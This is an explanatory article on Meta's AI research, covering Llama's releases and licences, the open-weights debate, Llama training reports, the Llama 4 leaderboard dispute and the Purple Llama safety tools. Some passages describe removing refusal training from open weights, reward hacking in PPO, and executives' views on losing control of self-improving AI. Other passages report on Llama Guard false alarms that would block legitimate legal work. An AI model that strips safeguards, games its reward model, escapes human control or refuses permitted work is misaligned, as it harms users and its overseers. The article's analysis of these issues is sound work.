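# Meta's AI research publications: Llama, Purple Llama and the Frontier AI Framework

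## Meta's AI labs and how they release their work

Meta Platforms, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has published research on artificial intelligence since 2013. Outside the field it is best known for Llama, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can write, answer questions and produce code. Between 2023 and 2025 Meta let almost anyone download Llama models and run them on their own machines, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their leading models on their own servers and sold access. Meta also published a set of safety tools, Purple Llama, and in 2025 a Frontier AI Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. It gives away some models in its newer Muse family and keeps others to itself.

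### From FAIR to Meta Superintelligence Labs

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, hired Yann LeCun in December 2013 to start a laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR). LeCun, a professor at New York University, had helped develop the neural networks that computers use to recognise images. FAIR, whose F now stands for "Fundamental", worked much like a university department, with researchers writing papers for scientific conferences and putting their code online. Its most influential release is probably PyTorch (2017), a free programming library for building and training neural networks, which OpenAI made its standard tool in 2020. FAIR's researchers also spent years training vision models without human labels, by hiding part of an image or video and training the model to predict what was missing.

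FAIR researchers built the first LLaMA model and announced it in February 2023. That month, Zuckerberg set up a separate product group, GenAI, to put text and image generation into Meta's apps. GenAI took over Llama starting with the second version.

That arrangement lasted until Llama 4, which was poorly received in April 2025. Two months later Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, Meta's first chief AI officer (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026). Wang runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Zuckerberg announced on 30 June 2025. ("Superintelligence" means AI well beyond human ability.) The new division combined FAIR, the Llama team and the main infrastructure units, according to AIwire (2025). In October Meta cut about 600 jobs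 there, including some at FAIR, but spared TBD Lab, the new team that trains the large language models. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to found his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

FAIR, which made the first LLaMA, continues as one of the division's four groups, alongside TBD Lab and the groups for products and infrastructure, but it no longer trains Meta's main language models. AI Engineer, an events organisation for software developers, lists Rob Fergus, one of FAIR's founders, as head of the lab's longer-term research. The work on that list is mostly about perception. V-JEPA 2 is a world model, which learns to predict how a scene will develop. It learns from video, and the researchers used it to plan physical actions after adding a small amount of robot data. Segment Anything picks out objects in pictures. Meta extended it to 3D reconstruction in November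 2025 and to isolating single sounds in a recording that December.

### What the company publishes

Meta publishes its work in several forms, and outsiders can check some much more fully than others. A research paper describes a method and the experiments behind it, ideally in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. A model card is a much shorter document that accompanies a model. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026), for instance, gives the authors, release date and licence. Cards usually also list intended uses, test scores and known weaknesses.

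Those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Meta reported that one mode of its Muse Spark model reached 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark built by other organisations. Meta also builds benchmarks, some of them for safety. Purple Llama contains both benchmarks and safety tools, which are software that developers run alongside a model. A safety classifier, for example, is a second model that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe.

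A risk framework sets out in advance which catastrophes a company will test for and what results would stop a release. Meta has renamed its framework twice. It was called the Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework by April 2026, and the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework by October 2026.

A preparedness report applies the framework to one model. It gives the results of the severe-risk tests, describes the safeguards and explains why Meta decided to deploy the model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) refers readers to such a report for the full results. The report can come out after the model. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta offered the model and its card for download immediately and promised the full evaluation report "soon", so anyone could download the model before they could read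 Meta's complete case for releasing it.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A trained language model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts billions of them to improve the model's predictions. Anyone who has the file can run the model or train it further without asking its maker. A model has open weights if anyone may download the file, usually under a licence and usually without the training data.

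Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token (a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word). At one byte per parameter, the file would take up about 816 gigabytes. Meta ran the model on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory.

A company that keeps its model's weights private can retrain the model, block a user or switch the service off. These measures don't affect copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Meta can take down its own download page and sue someone who breaks the licence, but existing copies keep working. Meta also gets no record of what people do with copies that run on their own hardware.

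### The terms of release, 2023 to 2026

Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights only for non-commercial research, to applicants it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but these could not remove the copies already on private machines.

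When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it stopped trying to select its users. The Llama 2 community licence allowed free commercial use, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. In practice, this restriction applied to a handful of Meta's largest rivals. Users could not use Llama's output to improve other large language models, and they had to follow an acceptable use policy that banned weapons development, among many other things. From Llama 3.1, Meta allowed training on the output if the resulting model carried "Llama" in its name. From Llama 3.2, it withheld the licence for image-processing models from people and companies based in the European Union.

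Zuckerberg made the general case for this policy in July 2024, in an open letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. "I believe that open-source is necessary for a positive AI future," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But on a podcast the same year, he said that releasing a model openly might no longer be safe after a significant change in what AI could do.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, denies that Llama is open source. Its definition bars licences from discriminating against particular people or groups, as the 700-million-user rule does, and from ruling out fields of use, as Meta's acceptable use policy does. In October 2024 the organisation added a definition for AI systems, which also requires the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to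 build a substantially equivalent system. Llama does not meet that definition either. Meta replied that it disagreed with the new definition, that no single definition of open-source AI exists, and that the older ones do not fit the complexity of current models. The term "open weights" avoids the dispute because it means only that people can download the model's weights.

In a July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg was more cautious in public than before, suggesting that Meta would be selective about what it opened, as Hypebeast reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*. Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without releasing the weights. People could use the model in Meta's own apps, and selected partners had a private preview of an API, which lets their software send requests to Meta's servers.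 Kahn called this "even more proprietary" than the models of Meta's rivals, which any developer could pay to use. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

Meta began to do so on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta made it by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, in this case one from the Muse family. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the legal notices. The licence does not limit the number of users or list banned purposes. The developer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the licence as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". It addresses the Open Source Initiative's complaint about licence terms, but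 licensing the weights does not disclose the training data.

On the same day, Meta promised to open a version of a much larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). When it released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September, it would not say whether it would open that model's weights, as Constantin reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The larger open model arrived on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, under a new "Muse Model License with limited commercial terms" instead of the Apache licence. The new terms are tighter, letting "many developers", but not all, use the model for free. Muse Wonder, an even more advanced model that Meta had launched shortly before, stays proprietary, Kitson noted in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

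### The arguments over open weights

Meta's oldest argument for releasing model weights is about access, since a university, a hospital or a small company can adapt a downloaded model to its own needs, keep its data in-house and go on using the model even if the supplier's prices change. A second argument, prominent in the 2024 letter, comes from open-source software, where many independent reviewers find faults that the maker missed. Researchers can examine released weights directly and repeat their tests on exactly the same model, which they cannot do with a service that its owner may change at any time.

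Zuckerberg's main argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay he published on 10 August 2026 along with Muse Glimmer, is that the main danger of superintelligence lies in one person, company or government having it alone. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, he expects justice would work better than it does today. Similarly, he argues that a single attacker with superintelligence could break into almost anything, but universal access would let defenders repair every system. Much of this supports wide access of any kind, which free apps would also provide. He presents open weights as one means among several, and he committed Meta to releasing "some" open models.

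Meta also has commercial reasons for giving its models away. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost it little, and that a widely used open model would protect Meta from depending on a competitor's platform. Time observed that the policy also put competitors under financial pressure. The first reason has weakened since then, because Meta now offers developers an API for its models, and in the 2026 essay Zuckerberg described an auction in which people would pay for more computing power.

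The main objection to open weights is that anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. Meta attributes Muse Spark's refusals to help with biological and chemical weapons to filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data (the text and images from which the model first learns), training the model afterwards to refuse, and putting guardrails around the running system. The guardrails are separate software, so someone who downloads a model can leave them out. The refusal training is stored in the weights, but further training on opposite examples can weaken or erase it. Only the filtering forces an attacker to find the missing material elsewhere. Meta acknowledges that open weights need their own precautions and gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before release. Critics in AI safety also say that deepfakes are already causing harm and that stronger models could cause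 worse. Time reported in 2024 that Zuckerberg considered most such fears unfounded.

Some critics of Zuckerberg's approach are concerned more with his idea of safety than with model weights. The newsletter Platformer objected that he had redefined AI safety as a matter of who holds power, when the pressing problem is whether anyone can control the systems. Three months after the essay, Meta's chief AI officer publicly raised the same problem.

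Wang was responding to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Meta's competitor Anthropic, who had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. On 22 November 2026 Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, as Lichtenberg reported in *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026). He found it equally hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors, or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, according to extracts that Giella published in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026). But he rejected the view that any of this was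 inevitable, and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

The tone is very different from that of the August essay, in which Zuckerberg found it "surprising" that AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom". On self-improvement, the two differ less than their tone suggests. Zuckerberg had warned that a system improving its own efficiency a hundredfold could end up with more effective computing power than everyone else combined. He also thought a lab that abstained would fall behind, so he proposed limiting self-improvement rather than banning it. Labs would give it enough computing power to stay competitive and commit the "significant majority" to people's own goals. When critics attacked the post, Wang defended himself by citing this proposal and Meta's decision to delay a Muse model for months.

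Zuckerberg and Wang disagree about what would keep people in charge. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg argues that many superintelligent agents, each serving a different person or business, would compete and hold one another in check. He wrote that an AI directing its own goals is "not inherently harmful by itself" as long as the overall balance favours people. Wang's second doubt is about the gap in ability between humans and the machines. Spreading such systems widely would not obviously narrow that gap, and he does not say what would in the published extracts.

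## What the Llama reports show about training and performance

Meta published long technical papers on the first three generations of Llama, with enough numbers for a reader to redo some of the calculations. It published much less on the fourth. Llama's scores are now of historical interest. Meta's newer Muse models have come closer to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic but have not overtaken them. In August 2026, the *Llama 4* page on Meta's developer site listed the older Llama models after the Muse models.

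### Why Meta trained small models for longer

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best model for a fixed training budget uses about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, which meant smaller models and more data than most labs were using. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) objected that this counts only the cost of training. A company trains a model once but runs it every time someone uses it, so a smaller model with extra training can be cheaper overall.

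Two rules of thumb estimate the computation needed to run and train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. A model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so running it takes about 2 × parameters FLOPs per token. Training also works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which adds about 4 FLOPs per parameter per token. Training therefore requires about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOPs in total.

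Under Hoffmann's recipe, a model with 10 billion parameters should be trained on 200 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. Touvron and colleagues trained their 7B model on 1 trillion tokens, about 143 per parameter and seven times the ratio in Hoffmann's recipe. This took about 4.2 × 10²² FLOPs, three and a half times as much compute. In use, the 7B model needs 14 billion operations per token, 6 billion fewer than the 10B model. That saving offsets the extra training compute after 5 trillion tokens. People who download the weights save compute from the first token, because Meta has already done the training.

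This calculation assumes that the two models are equally good. The LLaMA team did not test that directly and reported only that the 7B model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens. The calculated amount of training computation does fit their records. Training the 7B model took 82,432 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which implies about 140 trillion operations per second per chip, a little under half the chip's rated maximum.

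The 13B Llama model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175B model from 2020, on most benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 46.9% to GPT-3's 43.9%. The 65B model scored 63.4%, behind DeepMind's Chinchilla (67.5%) and Google's PaLM (69.3%). Touvron and colleagues suggested that it lagged because its training data included only 177 gigabytes of books and papers, while some competitors used up to 2 terabytes of books. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it because the models also differed in size, training length and other training data.

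### How Llama 2 learned from human preferences

A pretrained model continues whatever text it gets, which doesn't make it a good assistant. Companies with popular chatbots said little about how they turned such models into good assistants. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's method in detail, and this is probably the most useful part of the paper.

Meta began with 27,540 example prompts and answers from paid annotators. When it compared 180 of the human answers with the model's own, the model's were often just as good, so it shifted its effort to having annotators compare answers. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different versions of the model, chose the better one and rated how much better it was, from "significantly" down to "negligibly". Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches, so that annotators were always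 judging recent versions.

Next, Meta trained reward models to imitate the annotators. A reward model starts as a copy of the chat model, but its output is a single score instead of a prediction of the next token. Meta built one for helpfulness and another for safety because the two aims can conflict: detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful to the person who asked for them. Both learned by minimising this loss:

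$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's. The margin $m$ is larger when the annotator had a stronger preference. If the chosen answer is ahead by 1 point, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push harder to widen the gap.

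On comparisons held back from training, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. When annotators had rated one answer "significantly better", agreement rose to 80.7% for the helpfulness model and 94.3% for the safety model. When they had rated one "negligibly better", agreement was about 55%, though people also disagree more about close pairs.

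Meta first used the scores for rejection sampling. The 70B model generated several answers to each prompt, Meta kept the one the reward model scored highest, and it trained both the 70B chat model and the smaller models on those answers. For the third version, Meta used only samples from the second, and the model got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding back the best answers from all earlier versions.

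For the final version Meta added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. PPO updates the model in small steps, and each new batch of answers comes from the updated model. It tries to increase this quantity:

$$R(g \mid p) = \tilde{R}_c(g \mid p) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(g \mid p) \,\|\, \pi_0(g \mid p)\big)$$

The first term is a rescaled score for answer $g$ to prompt $p$. It comes from the safety model if the prompt has a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15, and otherwise from the helpfulness model. The second term is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for diverging from $\pi_0$, the model that PPO started with. Without the penalty, the model may learn to produce answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, a failure called reward hacking. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the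 unsafe answers scored above it.

In a study with about 4,000 prompts, three raters per prompt compared the 70B Llama 2 chat model with a March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Llama 2 won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Touvron and colleagues called the models comparable, but noted that the prompts did not cover real use, that the raters judged only the last answer in a conversation, and that different prompts or instructions could change the result. Agreement between raters was modest, from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where values near 1 are best, and was towards the bottom of that range for comparisons as close as this one. In a separate safety comparison, raters applied content standards that the team thought were likely to favour Llama.

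The comparison also had no coding or reasoning prompts, which probably helped Llama 2. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the pretrained 70B model solved 29.9% of the problems, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, the model behind that version of ChatGPT. So the near-tie holds for everyday conversation and is weak evidence of how the models compare at programming.

### Predicting a large model from small ones

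*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains how Meta's Llama Team used training runs that needed much less compute to choose the size of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, instead of training at that scale several times.

The team set a series of computing budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs. At each budget it trained models of different sizes, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. A larger model uses up the same budget on fewer tokens, so the prediction error plotted against the number of tokens forms a U-shaped curve. The bottom of the U marks the best split between size and data. The team then fitted a formula to these lowest points, in which $C$ is the budget and $N^{\star}$ the best number of tokens:

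$$N^{\star}(C) = A\,C^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.53,\; A = 0.29$$

For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 3,800 times the largest test budget, the team predicted 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. It trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The small difference shouldn't matter much, since the curves get flatter around their lowest point as budgets grow.

The rule of thumb for training compute gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which matches the stated total. The published figures are therefore consistent, but Meta may have used the same rule to get its total. The predicted data size is harder to reproduce. With the printed values of $A$ and $\alpha$, the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens instead of 16.55 trillion, and rounding explains only part of the gap.

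The reported optimum is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice the usual 20, so the ratio is not fixed. Meta trained its smaller models far past the optimum, for the reason the LLaMA team had given. It trained the 8B model on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

The team also predicted a benchmark score before the big run began. It used the computing budget to estimate how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, then converted that estimate into the share of questions the model would get right. The forecast was only slightly too low on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, which is a good result for such a long extrapolation. But this is a single benchmark, and an easy one for a model this size. The finished model scored 96.9%, and there is little room for a forecast to miss by much near the top of the scale.

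### Llama 4 and the leaderboard dispute

In April 2025, Meta published an announcement and a model card for Llama 4 instead of a full paper. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) collected the public facts in a single technical summary of the kind Meta had written itself for the earlier models.

Llama 4 uses a "mixture of experts", meaning that each token passes through only part of the network. Of the two models Meta released, Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion, but both use only 17 billion for each token. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) explains that Maverick learned partly from Behemoth, a teacher model with nearly 2 trillion parameters that was still in training. The announcement describes many choices without the experiments behind them. For example, Meta discarded at least half of its fine-tuning examples as too easy and reported that too much fine-tuning had limited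 what the model learned later, but it gave no measurements of the difference.

It did give a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard also known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The score put Meta in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* pointed out that nobody could download the version that earned it.

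LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site also published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers. The model wrote long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena tested the version that Meta had released, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AiNews reported. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that the rules did not forbid customised entries and that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". Meta replied that it experiments with many variants.

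Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the one for images. LMArena let some companies test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. This inflates the published score even if no variant is better than the others, because every rating is partly luck and the highest of many has probably benefited from more luck than most. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 points under one name and 1,069 under the other, with four other models ranked in between.

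How much Meta gained is unknown because Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of its private variants. Their simulations don't settle the question, since they put the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and began the study after finding that its own model appeared there less often than others. None of this undermines the count of variants or the basic statistical argument.

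A more serious accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in benchmark tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's vice-president for generative AI, publicly denied it. LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026, after leaving Meta, that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had not run the product group that built Llama 4, but his account supports the complaint about picking variants and extends it beyond LMArena. It does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because choosing the best model for each test is different from training on its questions.

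### What Meta discloses about its training data

Meta has not listed the sources of its text for any later generation as fully as it did for the first LLaMA.

| Model | Training data | What Meta disclosed about the sources |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | 1.0 to 1.4 trillion tokens | Seven named sources with the share of each, from web pages in Common Crawl (67%) to the question site Stack Exchange (2%) |
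| Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion tokens | "Publicly available sources", without names; nothing from Meta's own products |
| Llama 3 (2024) | About 15 trillion tokens | No list of sources; 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% other languages |
| Llama 4 (2025) | About 40 trillion tokens for Scout, 22 trillion for Maverick | Public and licensed data, public Facebook and Instagram posts, and conversations with Meta AI; no shares |

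Meta stayed open for longer about how it processes the text. The Llama 3 paper describes the cleaning process step by step, including how the team removed duplicate web addresses, documents and lines. Meta disclosed much less about Llama 4. The *Meta Transparency Report*, a scorecard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives Meta 5 of 20 points for training data and none for describing how it processes data. Meta also got no point for computing power, because it reported 7.38 million chip-hours and the assessors wanted FLOPs. A rough estimate based on the parameters each model uses per token is about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for Scout and 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick. Both are far below the figure for the largest Llama 3 model, but they leave out the computing power used to train Behemoth.

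The scorecard is part of a yearly comparison of AI companies on 100 points of disclosure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that Meta had lost 29 points in a year, about half its score. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025. Some of the fall reflects a harder test, since the researchers had replaced or changed all but 9 of the 100 questions and the average score fell from 58 to about 40. But Meta submitted its own answers for Llama 4, so the missing information is not just what the researchers failed to find.

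Disclosing training sources can create legal risk. The writers who sued in Kadrey v. Meta cited the LLaMA paper's mention of Books3, a collection of pirated books. But in June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta's training was fair use because the writers had not shown harm to the market for their work.

### What a developer's own scores can establish

A company's benchmark table is most reliable for comparing its own models, if the same team tested them all in the same way. One such comparison is Meta's MMLU result, in which Llama 2 70B beat LLaMA 65B by 68.9% to 63.4%. Comparisons with other companies' models are less reliable, partly because small choices about how to run the test can change the ranking. In Llama 3's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Llama 3 405B on MMLU by 89.9% to 87.3% when the models saw five worked examples first, but Llama 3 405B won by 88.6% to 88.3% when they saw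 no examples and had room to reason step by step.

Training data can distort a comparison even more. When the Llama Team added practice questions from two mathematics benchmarks at the end of pretraining, the 8B model's results on those benchmarks improved by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the 405B model's barely changed. Meta says it kept the practice sets for common benchmarks out of the data for this final stage. Outsiders can't confirm that without the data. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

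A published score also has to come from the model that people can use. When LMArena retested Maverick, the released model did not achieve the ranking Meta had advertised.

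## How well the Purple Llama safety tools work

Meta launched Purple Llama on 7 December 2023 with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and CyberSecEval, a benchmark for the security risks of models that write code. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) explains that the "purple" comes from "purple teaming" in computer security, which combines the work of a red team that attacks a system and a blue team that defends it. Most of the published evidence on these tools comes from Meta's own tests, so it warrants the same caution as the company's benchmark scores.

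### How Llama Guard judges a conversation

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how they turned the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, into a classifier. For each judgement, the model reads a block of text with four parts:

1. The task, which is to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's.
2. A numbered list of hazards, with a description of what is and isn't acceptable under each. The original six were violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm.
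3. The conversation.
4. The output format. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line must give the codes of the hazards.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply counts as criminal planning.

"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as its first token serves as a score between 0 and 1:

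$$s(x) = P(\text{first token is "unsafe"} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the whole block of text. A developer sets a threshold, and the system flags any message that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more unsafe messages but also produces more false alarms. To get a score for one hazard, the developer leaves only that hazard on the list.

Since the list of hazards is part of the input, developers can replace it with their own without retraining the model. They can provide only the new hazards and their descriptions (zero-shot use) or add two to four examples of each (few-shot use). This works only if the model uses the list it is given instead of the one most common in its training data. The team therefore deleted random hazards from the lists in the training examples. In some examples, it deleted exactly the hazards that the message fell under and changed the correct answer to "safe".

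The dataset has 13,997 prompts, each with a reply. The prompts came from Anthropic's published data on harmlessness, a Llama model wrote the replies, and Meta's in-house red team labelled both. About half were safe (7,228 prompts and 6,550 replies). The rest were spread very unevenly across categories, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning and only 89 under suicide and self-harm. Meta trained on three quarters of the data and tested on the rest, which left roughly two dozen self-harm prompts in the test.

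The team compared classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall, or the detection rate, is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags.

| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
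| Meta's own test, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own test, replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard had its largest lead on Meta's own test, but that result is the weakest evidence of how well it works. Its training and test examples came from the same pool, and the same red team labelled them by the same rules. The test also measured the other two services against rules they weren't built to apply. OpenAI's service, for example, has no category for illegal weapons and scored 0.035 on those prompts.

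OpenAI's set of 1,680 prompts favored OpenAI's own service. Llama Guard nearly matched that service when given only a description of OpenAI's hazards, and surpassed it, scoring 0.872, when also given a few examples. ToxicChat is the fairest of the three tests because it contains messages from real users and none of the classifiers had trained on it. Llama Guard also scored highest there, but by a smaller margin. All the classifiers scored much lower on ToxicChat, though this measure also tends to fall when a test contains fewer unsafe messages.

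The paper's appendix compares Llama Guard with GPT-4, a general model with no special training for the job. On Meta's own test, GPT-4 caught 94.7% of the unsafe prompts and Llama Guard caught 86.4%. Llama Guard's special training mainly reduced false alarms, as 12% of its flags were wrong, compared with 28% of GPT-4's.

### Newer versions and the false-alarm problem

Llama Guard 3 followed in July 2024. It works in eight languages, according to Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024). It covers 14 hazards, 13 of which follow a standard from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. The new hazards include defamation, privacy, election misinformation and specialised financial, medical or legal advice. Meta added the fourteenth, which covers attempts to make a model run harmful programs.

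A separate version, Llama Guard 3 11B Vision, judges pictures together with text. According to Microsoft's page on the model, it has more trouble with prompts than with replies, because the meaning of a question such as "how do I buy this" depends on what the picture shows.

Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, handles text and images in one model with 12 billion parameters. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, keeping the part of the network that every token passes through and discarding the 16 specialised "experts" beside it. The model card, which NVIDIA also hosts, gives these results for chatbot replies in Meta's in-house test:

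| Material | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Change in detection rate from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | +4 points |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | −2 points |
| One image | 41% | 9% | +10 points |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | +20 points |

Even on Meta's test, Llama Guard 4 misses three in ten unsafe English replies and more than half of those in the other languages tested. Its false-alarm rate is lower, at 11%, but matters more in practice because most messages are harmless.

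Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 English replies, of which 1 in 100 is unsafe. Llama Guard 4 would flag 69 of the 100 unsafe replies. It would also flag 11% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is 1,089. The share of flagged replies that really are unsafe is then

$$\frac{69}{69 + 1089} \approx 6\%$$

If half of the replies were unsafe, as in the data for the first Llama Guard, 86% of the flags would be correct at the same two rates. If 1 reply in 100 were unsafe, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7% for half of the flags to be correct.

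The real share of flagged replies that are unsafe could be higher or lower than 6%. Meta averaged its rates over 13 hazards with equal weight, but some hazards are more common than others in real traffic. If the safe replies in its test were borderline, ordinary conversations about recipes and homework would trigger fewer false alarms. A false alarm matters little if the developer sends flagged replies to a slower, more careful check, but blocking them all would mean about 16 wrongly blocked replies for each correct one.

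In an independent test, the false-alarm rates were far higher. *Poly-Guard* (2025) is a collection of test sets based on the safety rules of particular fields. On one of its legal sets, Llama Guard 4 flagged 63% of the safe examples, Llama Guard 3 (8B) 60% and Llama Guard 2 90%. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail flagged 11%. The first Llama Guard and two other tools flagged none, but a tool that never flags anything would also score 0% on this measure.

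Part of the difference may come from the definitions. Meta's newer list treats specialised legal advice as a hazard, so a legal question that *Poly-Guard* counts as safe might break Meta's rules. That would fit the first version's score of zero, since its six hazards don't include legal advice. With the default settings, the filter would still stop most of a law firm's legitimate work, and the firm would need to rewrite the hazard list and retest the filter.

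### What CyberSecEval measures

In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) began by asking how often models write insecure code and how often they help with attacks.

To test whether models write insecure code, the team wrote 189 rules covering eight programming languages. The rules recognise 50 common weaknesses, such as the use of an outdated function that lets an attacker overwrite memory. The team ran them over public code to find examples of these weaknesses. In one kind of test, the model gets the ten lines before the mistake and continues the code. In the other, a language model turns the faulty passage into a request in plain English, and the model under test writes code to fulfil it. The same rules then check the code from both tests.

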